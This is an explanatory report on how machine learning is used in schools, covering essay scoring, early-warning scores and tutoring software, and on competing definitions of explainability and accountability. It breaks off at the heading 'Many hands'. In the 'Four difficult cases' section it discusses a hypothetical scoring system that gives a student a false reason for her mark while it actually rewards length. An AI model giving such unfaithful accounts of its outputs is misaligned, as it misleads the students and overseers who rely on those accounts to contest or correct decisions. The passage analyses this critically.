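# Explainability and accountability of machine-learning systems in education

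## How machine learning is used in schools and why its outputs are hard to explain

In machine learning, a computer derives the rules for a task from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Schools, universities and exam bodies use it to mark essays, predict which students will fail, choose the next exercise in a tutoring program, sort applications and flag suspected cheating. Students, teachers and regulators often ask that these systems be explainable, meaning that people can understand the systems' behaviour, and accountable, meaning that someone has to justify the decisions and answer for them. The systems are difficult to explain, partly because of how the software works and partly because of how institutions buy and run it.

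### The main uses

Texas has used automated scoring since December 2023 for the written answers in its statewide school tests, called STAAR. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a scoring engine marks every English-language answer first, and human scorers then mark at least a quarter of them again. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported 64,489 requests from schools to rescore reading answers that spring, up from 21,620 the year before. Human rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had originally given 58% of those scores and people 42%, but we can't tell from this which errs more often without knowing how many of the contested answers each had marked.

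An early-warning system predicts which pupils are at risk of failing or dropping out. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Nevada uses, which is made by Infinite Campus. The software takes about 70 data points on each pupil, including grades, attendance, behaviour and economic stability, and uses the records of earlier cohorts to estimate how likely the pupil is to graduate on time. The state counts pupils in the lowest fifth of these "GRAD scores" as at risk. In fiscal year 2025, schools received an extra $3,294 for each pupil funded in that category.

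Tutoring software keeps a running estimate of what each student knows, called a learner model. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, describe two loops in such programs. An inner loop gives hints on the current task, and an outer loop updates the learner model and picks the next tasks. The language app Duolingo, for instance, predicts whether a user will remember a given word.

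Universities can use models to evaluate large numbers of applications for admission. A typical model predicts an applicant's first-year results from school grades and entrance test scores. Supporters hope these models will avoid the biases of human readers, but critics argue that a model trained on biased past decisions repeats the bias across many applications.

AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a submitted essay. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added one in 2023. Because the estimate is statistical, some students who wrote every word themselves will get a high score.

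Language models, the technology behind chatbots, now do marking and tutoring too. The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) describes tools that the company Legend.org is developing for a consortium of 400 schools. The tools will make a first assessment of papers, recorded talks and artwork against the school's standards, and the teacher will choose the final grade.

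### From past examples to a prediction

Kieser and colleagues imagine a small early-warning system for a physics exam. It uses two measurements of each student: knowledge of physics, and knowledge of how to go about solving a problem. Each measurement is a *feature*. The *model* is the formula that turns features into an output. It might look like this, with everything on a scale of 0 to 100:

predicted exam mark = 10 + 0.5 × physics knowledge + 0.3 × problem-solving knowledge

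The numbers 10, 0.5 and 0.3 are the model's *parameters*. A student with 40 for physics knowledge and 50 for problem-solving gets 10 + (0.5 × 40) + (0.3 × 50) = 45. If the pass mark is 50, the system flags her as likely to fail. That output is a *prediction*, a word the field uses for any model output, including a mark for an essay the student has already written.

The computer finds the parameters itself, through a process called *training*. It starts with arbitrary values, runs the formula on past students whose marks are known, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. If a past student with the same two measurements scored 55, the prediction of 45 was too low, so the computer raises the parameters slightly. After many rounds, the developers test the model on students they had kept out of the training data.

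The Texas engine went through the same steps, with human marks as the target. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency gathered 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. The agency then tests the engine on answers new to it and requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. The engine also outputs a confidence value with each score, and the agency sends low-confidence answers to a person. These answers are often on the border between two marks.

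A high rate of agreement with human markers doesn't show which qualities of an essay a scoring engine responds to. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run a company that uses AI to judge pupils' writing, distinguish reliability (whether a repeat would give the same result) from validity (whether the result means what it should) in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026). They give the example of a ten-word spelling test, on which markers would agree almost perfectly even though the score would be a poor measure of writing.

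A *neural network* chains together many small formulas arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result, such as turning every negative number into zero. Without this second step, all the layers together would be equivalent to one weighted sum like the formula above. Training uses back-propagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much to adjust each parameter.

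The number of parameters grows quickly. *Beyond Grades* (Anido-Rifón, 2026) describes a network trained on 4,230 student-course records, each with 26 features, to predict five things, such as missing assignments and exam performance. Even a modest network for this task, with two middle layers of 64 units, would have 6,213 parameters, compared with three in the physics formula. Nobody assigns meanings to the values in the middle layers, and a single unit usually doesn't stand for something like effort or prior knowledge.

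A *large language model* is a neural network with billions of parameters, trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word from the text before it. To get a mark, a teacher supplies the essay and the criteria, and the model generates its response one piece at a time. It can do this even if its developers never trained it on answers from that exam.

### What the success rate leaves out

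Suppose the physics early-warning system is finished and its developers test it on 1,000 students. Kieser and colleagues give these hypothetical results:

| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to fail | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Predicted to pass | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that were right, which here is (30 + 900) / 1,000 = 93%. A system that never flagged anybody would score higher, at 95%, because 950 of the 1,000 students passed.

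*Recall* is the share of failing students whom the system caught, which here is 30 of 50, or 60%. The other 20 got no warning. Tossing a coin for each student would catch about half of the failing students, but it would flag some 500 people, 475 of whom would pass. This system flags only 80, so Kieser and colleagues are too harsh in calling its result only slightly better than a coin toss.

*Precision* is the share of flagged students who went on to fail. Here it was 30 / 80 = 37.5%, so most of the warnings were false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a warning leads to. An unneeded offer of extra help does little harm compared with an unneeded summer at school.

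Suppose Ana is one of the 80 flagged students. She can learn from these figures that three in eight students in her group failed, but not why the system put her in it. Kieser and colleagues point out that her teacher needs the uncertainty of this one prediction, since precision is an average over many students. That would help the teacher decide how seriously to take the flag, but even a figure for Ana herself, say 80%, wouldn't explain why the system flagged her.

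Predictions from the three-parameter formula are easy to explain. Ana is the student with 40 for physics knowledge and 50 for problem-solving. If the average student has 70 and 60, the formula gives that student a predicted mark of 63, which is 18 more than Ana's. Physics knowledge accounts for 15 of those marks (30 × 0.5) and problem-solving for 3 (10 × 0.3), so her teacher can see which scores lowered her prediction, but not why those scores are low. In a neural network, the effect of one feature generally depends on the values of all the others, and no single parameter is the weight of physics knowledge.

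Anna Colquitt of the Guinn Center, a policy research group, found that school leaders struggle to decide what help an at-risk pupil needs when they don't know how much each factor counts in the GRAD score, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride'*.

### Three sources of opacity

Machine-learning systems can be opaque for several reasons. The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three in 2016. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reports her terms for them as intentional concealment (secrecy), technical illiteracy (lack of expertise) and cognitive mismatch (the scale of the model).

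Nevada's GRAD score is partly secret. A list of the 75 factors behind it is public, but their weights are not, according to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. Secrecy can also keep a system out of use. *Machine learning for human learners* (Webb, Fluck and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers in Australia tested an engine for marking a national writing test and found it as consistent as very experienced markers and hard to trick. The authorities did not adopt it because the vendor's commercial confidentiality conflicted with the need for explainability.

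Disclosing how a system works would, at least in principle, end the secrecy around it, but many of the people affected could not use the information. A parent without statistical training learns little from a table of a model's weights. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes better education in computing and independent experts to advise the people affected. Even experts may not have enough time. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version.

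The scale of a model can make its predictions hard to explain, even for an expert with full access to it. An expert with all 6,213 parameters of the small network could check every multiplication and still be unable to explain its prediction in terms of attendance or homework. No person could even check the arithmetic of a language model with billions of parameters. Rost (2026) makes a similar distinction outside education in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate reoffending, is a fairly simple statistical model protected as a trade secret, so forced disclosure could open it to scrutiny. Rost argues that full access to the parameters does not solve the problem for the most capable current models.

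A school should therefore find out which obstacle it faces before asking for a remedy. Publishing the GRAD weights would end the secrecy in Nevada, but their usefulness to a principal would depend on the kind of model they belong to.

### Fixed models and random outputs

A neural network's parameters stop changing once training ends, so the same input then always gives the same output. Webb and colleagues make a common error when they call deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, "non-deterministic" and give this as a further reason why neural networks need explaining. They argue that back-propagation makes the system adapt through training, but back-propagation runs only during training. They note elsewhere in the article that developers typically train models on static datasets and have to retrain them to bring in new data. Texas officials likewise say their scoring engine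 does not learn from one answer to the next, Menchaca reports.

Results can still change when the input or the model changes, and these two causes are easy to confuse. *Campus Analytics Suite*, a guide to the Infinite Campus software, describes an analysis that updates constantly as schools enter new data, so a newly recorded absence can change a pupil's score. The Texas Education Agency's study of its 2024 scoring refers to reprogramming the scoring engine during the test window, using marks from human scorers. An essay run through the engine before and after such a change can get two different marks.

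Training involves chance because developers usually start a network from random parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) identifies sensitivity to starting conditions as one reason the learning process is hard to understand. Two training runs on the same data can produce networks that disagree about a borderline student, although each network, once trained, will give the same answer about that student every time.

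A language model can give the same essay different marks on different runs because of sampling. Its network outputs a probability for each possible next word, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the network gives 60% to a mark of 4 and 40% to a mark of 3, the essay will get a 4 in about six runs out of ten. If the operator sets the software to always pick the most likely word, the essay will get a 4 every time, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding in the hardware.

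This distinction matters for accountability because an exam board can reproduce a disputed mark from a deterministic model if it has kept the essay and the exact version of the model, but for a model that samples its output it also needs a record of the random draw. Reproducing a mark doesn't explain it, and a network that always gives the same essay the same mark can be as opaque as any other.

### Practice exercises and exam grades

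How much a lack of explanation matters depends on the consequences of the output. If a vocabulary app wrongly predicts that a learner has forgotten a word, she sees the word once more, gets it right, and the app corrects its estimate. Webb and colleagues conclude that the lack of explanations is not a significant concern for apps like Duolingo when they are used informally or to supplement lessons. Small errors could add up if a school let such a program direct a child's whole course, but a teacher who sees the child's work has many chances to notice them.

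A wrong exam grade can't be corrected in the next exercise. It goes on a record, and other institutions act on it. Kieser and colleagues therefore class exam scoring, admissions and early-warning systems as high-stakes uses in which people must be able to understand at least the crucial parts of the decision. European Union law puts most educational uses in its high-risk category. Rescoring an exam may not establish the right grade, because it shows whether the machine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the scores went up when Dallas had thousands of STAAR answers rescored. A Texas judge was not persuaded that this proved the scoring engine wrong.

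The stakes also come from how the software is used. Many states and districts have contracted with Infinite Campus for its early-warning analysis, in which a low score can prompt a counsellor to talk to a pupil. Nevada appears to be the only one that uses it to allocate public money. The Great Basin Sun reported that the Washoe County school district's at-risk funding fell from $15 million to $10 million after the state switched to the GRAD score.

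## What explainability means

If a principal asks Nevada to explain a pupil's GRAD score, the state could publish the model's weights, list the records that lowered the pupil's score, or argue that pupils in the lowest fifth of scores are the right group to fund. People use *explainability* for all three answers. They also use *interpretability* and *transparency*, sometimes as synonyms and sometimes with meanings that vary between papers.

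In this report, explainability is the degree to which someone can make a system's behaviour understandable to a given person. Interpretability is narrower. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own workings, as Ana's teacher can with the three-parameter physics formula. Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its training data, code, accuracy or purpose, whether or not anybody understands them. Few researchers use the terms in exactly this way.

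### Competing definitions

Webb and colleagues define explainability as the ability to understand and explain "in human terms" what is happening inside a machine-learning model, a wording they credit to the software company Itransition. They use the term more broadly than this, adopting a list of six kinds of explanation that includes what data a model used and who was in charge of it. Neither fact is about how the model works, so under a strict reading of the definition, a school that told parents only these things would have explained nothing. Webb and colleagues also warn that explainability depends on the context, and that researchers have no agreed measure of how good an explanation is.

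The computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability more loosely, as the ability to explain or present a system in terms people can understand. They start from a dictionary entry and concede that nobody has a formal definition of explanation. Under their definition, the model can remain a black box, a system whose workings nobody can see or follow, as long as someone can present its behaviour understandably. Their "interpretability" is therefore close to explainability in the sense above.

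Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish global from local explanations. A *global* explanation covers the model's general patterns, such as how much physics knowledge counts for students overall. A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as why the system flagged Ana. They suggest that people looking for bias may need a global explanation, and people who want a specific decision justified may need a local one. The general rule in the physics formula also explains individual cases, because each point of physics knowledge adds half a mark for every student, but this usually isn't true of a neural network, where the features interact.

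Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that interpretability isn't a single idea at all. Lipton uses it as an umbrella term for *transparency*, which is about how a model works, and *post-hoc explanation*, which is any further useful information that someone can get out of the model after training. Lipton's "transparency" has nothing to do with disclosure. It is a property of the model, and it comes at three levels:

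- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The physics formula takes a few seconds with a pencil, while the small network with 6,213 parameters would take many hours.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "half a mark for each point of physics knowledge".
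- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear formula will arrive at one particular solution. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Decomposability can give less insight than it seems to. Lipton points out that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. The same could happen with hours of tutoring in an early-warning system. Struggling students get more tutoring, so a model without their earlier grades might associate tutoring with failure. A teacher could read that weight correctly and still wrongly conclude that tutoring does harm.

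Post-hoc explanations include a written comment from a second model, a picture, a comparison with similar cases, and a score for each feature's effect on one prediction, as in the methods LIME and SHAP. They don't have to show how the model works. Lipton adds that people can offer only post-hoc explanations. For example, when a teacher writes "weak conclusion" beside a mark, the mental process behind the comment may differ from the one behind the mark.

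### How the terms became mixed up

Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review*, looked at research on explainable AI in education from 2020 to August 2023 and found 15 definitions in 19 studies. This count is a little high, because three of the definitions are nearly the same sentence about methods that let human experts understand a system's results, and another describes a technique for analysing how an individual student learns rather than a way to explain a model. But the count may be too low for the field as a whole, because their script kept only studies with terms such as "explainable" in the title and would have missed studies that define the same idea under another name.

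Studies differ on whether explainable AI is a set of techniques, a field of research, a type of AI, an ability of machines or a movement. Some definitions require people to understand the system's results, and others its decision-making process. Under the three definitions that name experts as the audience, a dashboard that data scientists could read but pupils could not would still count as explainable.

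One definition in the review includes the purpose of increasing trust. Altukhi and Pradhan attribute it to Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education*. This makes a hoped-for effect part of the definition. If a school's scoring engine is bad, a good explanation of it ought to reduce trust, and it would be odd to say the explanation had failed for that reason.

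Kieser and colleagues added two notes to their published chapter to correct its terms. They had credited Doshi-Velez and Kim with a definition of explainability, but the two had defined interpretability. Their diagram of Lipton's scheme also put explainability at the top, with transparency and interpretability beneath it, whereas Lipton put interpretability at the top. Kieser and colleagues call both mistakes an oversight and say that by "interpretability" they had mainly meant post-hoc explanation. Other researchers use the word for models that people can read without such explanation.

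Other papers have also changed Lipton's three levels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. If the inputs to the physics formula were called only "factor A" and "factor B", a student could do the arithmetic without knowing what it meant, so the formula would be simulatable but not decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) draws on Lipton but redefines algorithmic transparency as an open path from input to output, which drops the reference to training. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the literature as very difficult to follow, because papers on "explainability" are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa.

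Education researchers have added further definitions. Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin, in *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education*, call a process transparent only if the information it provides improves the understanding of the people who receive it. By this definition, the same product can be transparent to a programmer but a black box to a teacher. Issa and Romeike, in *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability*, treat explainability as one part of transparency and add the term *understandability*, which means a user's ability to form an accurate mental model of the system.

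Issa and Romeike are right to insist on accuracy, but it is hard to measure. They gave explanatory materials to students using an AI writing tool and surveyed them before and afterwards. Their reported results, from a sample of 18, cover attitudes such as willingness to use the tool, which can increase even when a student misunderstands how it works.

### Six kinds of explanation for one student

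Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published more practical guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about people. One part, *What goes into an explanation?*, lists six kinds of explanation, which an organisation can combine to suit the decision and the audience. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a data law that came into force in 2025.

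Suppose a college uses the physics early-warning system and it flags Ana. The college could give her an explanation of each kind:

| Kind | What it covers | What the college might tell Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | "Your predicted mark is 45 and the pass mark is 50. Your physics score lowered the prediction most." |
| Responsibility | Who develops and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | "The physics department runs the system. Write to the head of department if you want a person to look at your case." |
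| Data | What data the organisation used in the decision, and how | "We used your two test scores from October. We did not use your attendance." |
| Fairness | Steps to prevent bias, and whether the person received equal treatment | "Any student with your two scores gets the same prediction, whatever their sex or first language." |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | "In our last test, three in eight flagged students failed the exam. The system missed 20 of the 50 who failed." |
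| Impact | Steps to consider and monitor the system's effects on people | "A flag leads to an offer of tutoring and does not go on your record. We check each term whether the offers help." |

Only the rationale explains why Ana's scores led to a flag. The college could supply the other five even for a neural network that nobody understood. For example, it could check such a network for unequal treatment by changing the sex recorded in Ana's file, running the network again and seeing whether the prediction changed.

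The ICO also divides each kind of explanation into two. A *process-based* explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice when it designed and used the system, and an *outcome-based* explanation clarifies a particular result. "We tested the model for bias last summer" is a process-based fairness explanation. Even if that is true, Ana still wouldn't know whether the system had treated her fairly.

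Organisations can easily confuse performance measures, as the ICO does in its own example. It suggests maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives, which here are failing students the system misses, but raising precision reduces false alarms instead. A college worried about missing these students needs to raise recall, and would probably have to accept more false alarms to do so.

The impact explanation has also changed since the 2019 draft that Webb and colleagues quote. In the draft, it described the effects of a system and its decisions on the person and society. The current summary refers to the steps an organisation took to consider and monitor those effects. A college could meet that wording by describing its monitoring procedures, although the ICO's more detailed advice is still to tell people what a decision means for them.

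### The XAI-ED framework

Khosravi and colleagues designed XAI-ED, a framework for explainable AI (XAI) specifically in education. Developers use it to think through six aspects of an explanation: stakeholders, benefits, approaches, models, designs and pitfalls. The researchers apply it to four systems, including RiPPLE, a platform on which students write practice questions, review one another's work and receive recommended exercises.

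The stakeholders in RiPPLE are instructors, students and the researchers who study the platform. The intended benefits differ. Instructors, for instance, should be able to oversee the platform and raise concerns, while students should be able to regulate their own learning. "Approaches" are the forms an explanation takes. RiPPLE shows each student a bar for her competence in every topic, with a line for the class average. The model behind the bars extends the Elo system, which is used in chess to raise or lower a player's rating after each game. Under "designs", Khosravi and colleagues describe how the developers worked with academics from several disciplines and with four paid student partners. The pitfalls include an effect on behaviour, as some students said they tended to skip questions they were unsure about because a wrong answer would lower their rating.

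XAI-ED is a checklist, useful mainly for making developers name an audience and a purpose before they pick a technique. It doesn't settle what counts as a good explanation. Khosravi and colleagues borrow a definition from the researcher Tim Miller, by which a model is more interpretable the better people can grasp why it reached a decision or exactly reproduce what it does. These are different abilities, since a person can redo a neural network's arithmetic without understanding the result.

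The framework's list of pitfalls includes inaccurate explanations, but one of its examples, a learner model that overestimates what students know, is an error in the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, so a faithful explanation can accompany a bad output. If the software wrongly estimates that Ana has mastered a topic, and the bar on her screen shows that estimate, the bar is still faithful. Developers would have to retrain the model to fix a wrong estimate, whereas they would have to rewrite an unfaithful explanation. Khosravi and colleagues also mention unfaithful explanations, and warn that designers may be tempted to offer convincing but incorrect interpretations.

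Some researchers use *scrutable*, a more modest word than *explainable*, for tutoring software that lets learners look up what it has recorded about them and how it reasons. The word implies that looking things up takes effort and that learners may understand only some of what they find.

### Disclosure, justification and feedback

People often offer something else in place of an explanation. Disclosure is the easiest substitute, because the school only has to hand over facts, whether or not the person receiving them can use them. An explanation can work with very little disclosure. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that companies needn't share every detail of their products with schools, as long as what they do share is understandable.

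A justification gives reasons why a decision was right, while an explanation, in the sense that matters for checking a machine, says what caused it. The ICO conflates the two when it calls the primary aim of explaining a decision "justifying a particular result" to the person it affects, which assumes that the result deserves defending. On the same page, it also advises organisations to give people the rationale so that they can judge whether the reasoning is flawed and build a case against it. An organisation can pursue both aims when its decision was sound, but an honest account of what caused a wrong decision will make it harder to justify. Staff who think their job is to justify results will then be tempted to leave the cause out.

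Feedback is the substitute for explanation most specific to education. It is about the student's work, while an explanation of a mark is about whatever produced the mark. Khosravi and colleagues count feedback as a form of explanation, and it is one in the ordinary sense that a teacher who comments on an essay is explaining how to improve it. But if a scoring program prints the comment "add evidence for your second claim", this could be excellent advice even if the program gives no credit for evidence. A school can judge the comment as advice by whether students' next essays improve. If a student disputes her mark, the school has to find out whether the missing evidence lowered it.

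### Four difficult cases

The definitions give different answers in awkward cases. Imagine a student whose essay gets 3 out of 6 from an automated scoring system, at four colleges that treat her differently:

| What the student receives | Can she follow it? | Is it true of the model? | Does it justify the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete code and parameters of a large neural network | No | Yes | She can't tell |
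| Nothing, because the college keeps its simple formula secret | She could if she saw it | No account to judge | She can't tell |
| "Your argument lacks evidence", from a system that in fact responds to length | Yes | No | It might if it were true |
| "Your essay has 300 words, and our formula awards marks for length" | Yes | Yes | No |

The college that publishes its code is fully transparent in the sense of disclosure. It isn't transparent as Chaudhry and colleagues define the word, because nobody understands the network any better, and the network fails Lipton's test of simulatability. Publication still has some value, because a researcher could download the network, feed it altered versions of the essay and see how the mark changes. The student might then get an explanation, but it would come from the researcher's work rather than the code.

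The verdict on the secret formula depends on whether a definition describes the model or the people around it. Lipton's three levels describe the model, so the formula is simulatable even while it is kept secret. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition refers to an ability to explain, which the college has, since it could explain the formula in a minute. A college that advertised this system as explainable would be right in the sense that its staff could explain it, even though the student knows nothing about the formula.

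The false reason causes the most trouble for definitions that rest on understanding, because the student still understands the comment. Webb and colleagues could reject it because it doesn't describe what happens in the model, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition doesn't explicitly require an explanation to be true. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce misleading ones, deliberately or not. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have shown that decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

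Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several ways of testing explanations on people, and the choice of test matters here. In one, people see two explanations and pick the better one, and they could easily pick the false comment. In another, people use an explanation to predict what the model will do with a new input. A student who believed the comment would predict a high mark for a short essay full of evidence, but the system would give it a low one. Even this test can miss a false reason. If longer essays in the test usually contain more evidence, most of her predictions will be right, so the testers need to include short essays with plenty of evidence and long essays with little.

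The last college has the opposite problem. Say its formula is

mark = 1 + (number of words ÷ 150)

A system that marks essays only by length might give a 300-word essay 3 and a 450-word essay 4. A student can follow the whole model, every part of it has an obvious meaning, and the explanation she receives is exactly how the system produced her mark. By the definitions of Webb and colleagues, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Lipton, this system is about as explainable as one can be. It is also an indefensible way to mark essays, because she could raise her mark by adding 150 words of padding.

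The student now knows from the explanation what to complain about, but not whether complaining can change the decision. Lipton suggests that for decisions to be contestable, explanations must rest on claims that people can show to be false, and must come with a way of changing the decision when they are. The college's claim that her essay has 300 words is easy to check, but it is true, so checking it won't help her. She objects to the rule itself, so she needs a procedure in which someone will hear an argument about the rule.

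### What a claim of explainability has to include

Lipton recommends that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term specifically. The Alan Turing Institute opens its training module on explainability by asking what an organisation needs to explain and to whom. Both steps are necessary, but they aren't enough to deal with the false comment about evidence, which is addressed to a named student and concerns a particular mark. Anyone who claims that a system is explainable should therefore state what is explained, to whom, for what purpose and how faithfully.

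A school cannot test a company's claim that its scoring engine is explainable if the company says nothing more. It could test a more specific claim, such as "We show each student which of five features changed her mark most, so that she can decide whether to ask for a rescore. We altered those features in 200 essays, and the mark changed as our explanation predicted in 170 of them." The school could repeat that test. It could also decide that 30 failures are too many for a final exam, or that a student needs information beyond those five features to decide whether to ask for a rescore.

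## What accountability means

Accountability concerns whether anybody has to hear the complaint of the student whose college marks essays by length. Webb and colleagues call it the reverse of explainability, which flows through a system from the inputs to the decision. In their account, accountability flows back from the decision to the person who takes responsibility for it.

Webb and colleagues are right that accountability has to end with people. An explanation can stop at a word count or a weight, but accountability needs someone who can answer questions and change a mark. Their distinction between the two directions is less convincing, because explanations often run backwards too. When Ana's teacher asks why the physics system predicted a mark of 45, she starts with the output and works back to the two test scores. They also don't say whom the responsible person must answer to, and without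 that, accountability could mean only that someone is named as responsible.

### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a manager or a journalist.

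Suppose a Nevada legislative committee summons the state education department and asks why it distributes money by a score with secret weights. The department is the actor and the committee is the forum. Officials have to defend the choice as well as describe it, and the committee can cut the department's budget if the defence is poor. Putting the weights on the department's website would be transparency. Bovens considers transparency very important for accountability but not a form of it, because no particular body has to scrutinise what an agency publishes.

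Bovens argues that a relationship is one of accountability only if the actor may face consequences, since otherwise the actor is just handing over information. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can't formally punish anybody but can be very effective at getting redress. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

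Some of what schools and researchers call accountability does not meet this definition. Webb and colleagues give the example of TARDIS, an interview-training program that let young people inspect a timeline of their practice interviews. But nobody had to answer to them for what the timeline showed. The college in the earlier example told Ana to write to the head of the physics department if she wanted a person to look at her case. If the head can ignore her letter, the college has only given her someone to write to. Even if the head has to reply, the head's own department runs the system, so Ana would be asking the actor to serve as the forum.

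Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company that calls its scoring engine accountable is usually claiming the virtue, which is hard to check. A school can check the mechanism by asking who can question the company and what the company stands to lose if its answers are bad.

### Blame afterwards and norms beforehand

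Porayska-Pomsta and Rajendran (2019), in *Accountability in Human and Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making as the Basis for Diversity*, draw on the political scientist Melvin Dubnick to describe two common views of accountability in law and policy. On one view, accountability starts after something has gone wrong, when people look for an agent to blame, as they blamed the financial sector for the 2008 crisis. On the other, it starts beforehand, when an authority sets norms to prevent harm. Their example is the measures that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority imposed on the sector after the crisis.

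A district could investigate each time its early-warning system missed a pupil who later dropped out, or it could refuse to buy any system with a recall below 80%. An investigation can find causes that nobody foresaw, but it comes too late to help that pupil. A minimum recall protects pupils from the start, but only against the kind of error the district thought to measure.

Porayska-Pomsta and Rajendran find both views too rigid and prefer a relational one, also from Dubnick. On this view, the people affected have different and often conflicting expectations, and they negotiate who answers to whom, for what and when. Webb and colleagues cite the chapter for the first two views but leave out the relational one. They also recast the view about norms as society assessing how well machine-learning systems perform against norms such as fairness. Society could do that after a system had treated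 students unfairly, whereas Porayska-Pomsta and Rajendran describe norms that an authority sets in advance.

The relational view conflicts with Bovens's definition over participation. Porayska-Pomsta and Rajendran want the people affected by a system to be able to inspect and influence it. Bovens separates consultation and participation from accountability, because they provide input before a decision and involve no justification, judgement or consequences. Parents whom a district invites to help choose the features of an early-warning system have influenced it, but their participation doesn't oblige anyone to answer to them if the system later flags the wrong children.

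Bovens's definition is better for finding out whether accountability exists, because an investigator can check for each element. The relational view is more useful for deciding who should sit on the forum. For example, a panel of statisticians could judge a formula competently but not think to ask how being flagged affects a pupil with a disability.

### Responsibility, liability and traceability

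Suppose Ana's physics score was really 70 and a clerk typed 40 by mistake. With the correct score, the formula gives 10 + (0.5 × 70) + (0.3 × 50) = 60, so the system would not have flagged her.

*Traceability* is the ability to follow an output back through the records. The college has it if a log shows when somebody entered the 40 and from which account. *Responsibility* concerns who had a duty and who deserves blame. The clerk was careless, but a head of department who arranged no check on typed scores may deserve more of the blame. *Liability* is exposure to a legal remedy. If Ana lost a bursary over the flag, a court might order the college to pay her, even if the court couldn't tell which employee was at fault.

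*Accountability* depends on whether anyone has to explain the mistake to a body that can act on it. The college could have a complete log and know which clerk made the mistake without having to explain it to Ana or anyone else.

Engineers can build traceability, so technical work on accountability often concentrates on it. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording how data flow through chains of connected systems. Webb and colleagues imagine such a chain, in which a tutoring program gets its estimate of a student's emotional state from a separate detector. If the detector mistakes concentration for boredom, the tutoring program might set harder exercises. Its own log would show no error, so an investigator would also need the detector's records.

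*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) extends record-keeping to the whole process, from commissioning a system to the effects of its decisions and any later investigation. It also warns against recording indiscriminately. A court deciding who is liable for harm needs different information from a student deciding whether to appeal, and a log of a million lines is of little use to either.

Records don't establish who should be held accountable. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* states that a human is always ultimately responsible and that "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. This is a sound rule for an institution to adopt, but it doesn't specify which human is responsible.

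### Teachers as the ones who answer

In school policy, accountability has long meant judging schools and teachers by their students' test results. Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that from 2010 to 2015, many American states passed laws requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures of student performance. This older sense of accountability fits Bovens's definition quite well. The teacher is the actor, the district is the forum and dismissal is a possible consequence.

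Bovens traces the idea of accountability back to 1085, when William I made the property holders of England give a count of what they owned. Rulers then held their subjects to account, but today the word usually means that citizens hold the authorities to account. In schools it works in both directions, because a district can use a statistical model to hold its teachers to account, and the teachers can demand that the district account for the model.

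Webb and colleagues observe that teachers are currently accountable for what their students learn, and ask, without answering, who will be accountable if students learn from software. If a district makes a teacher use a tutoring program that she can't adjust and then judges her on the test results, she is being held accountable for choices the program's developers made.

### Many hands

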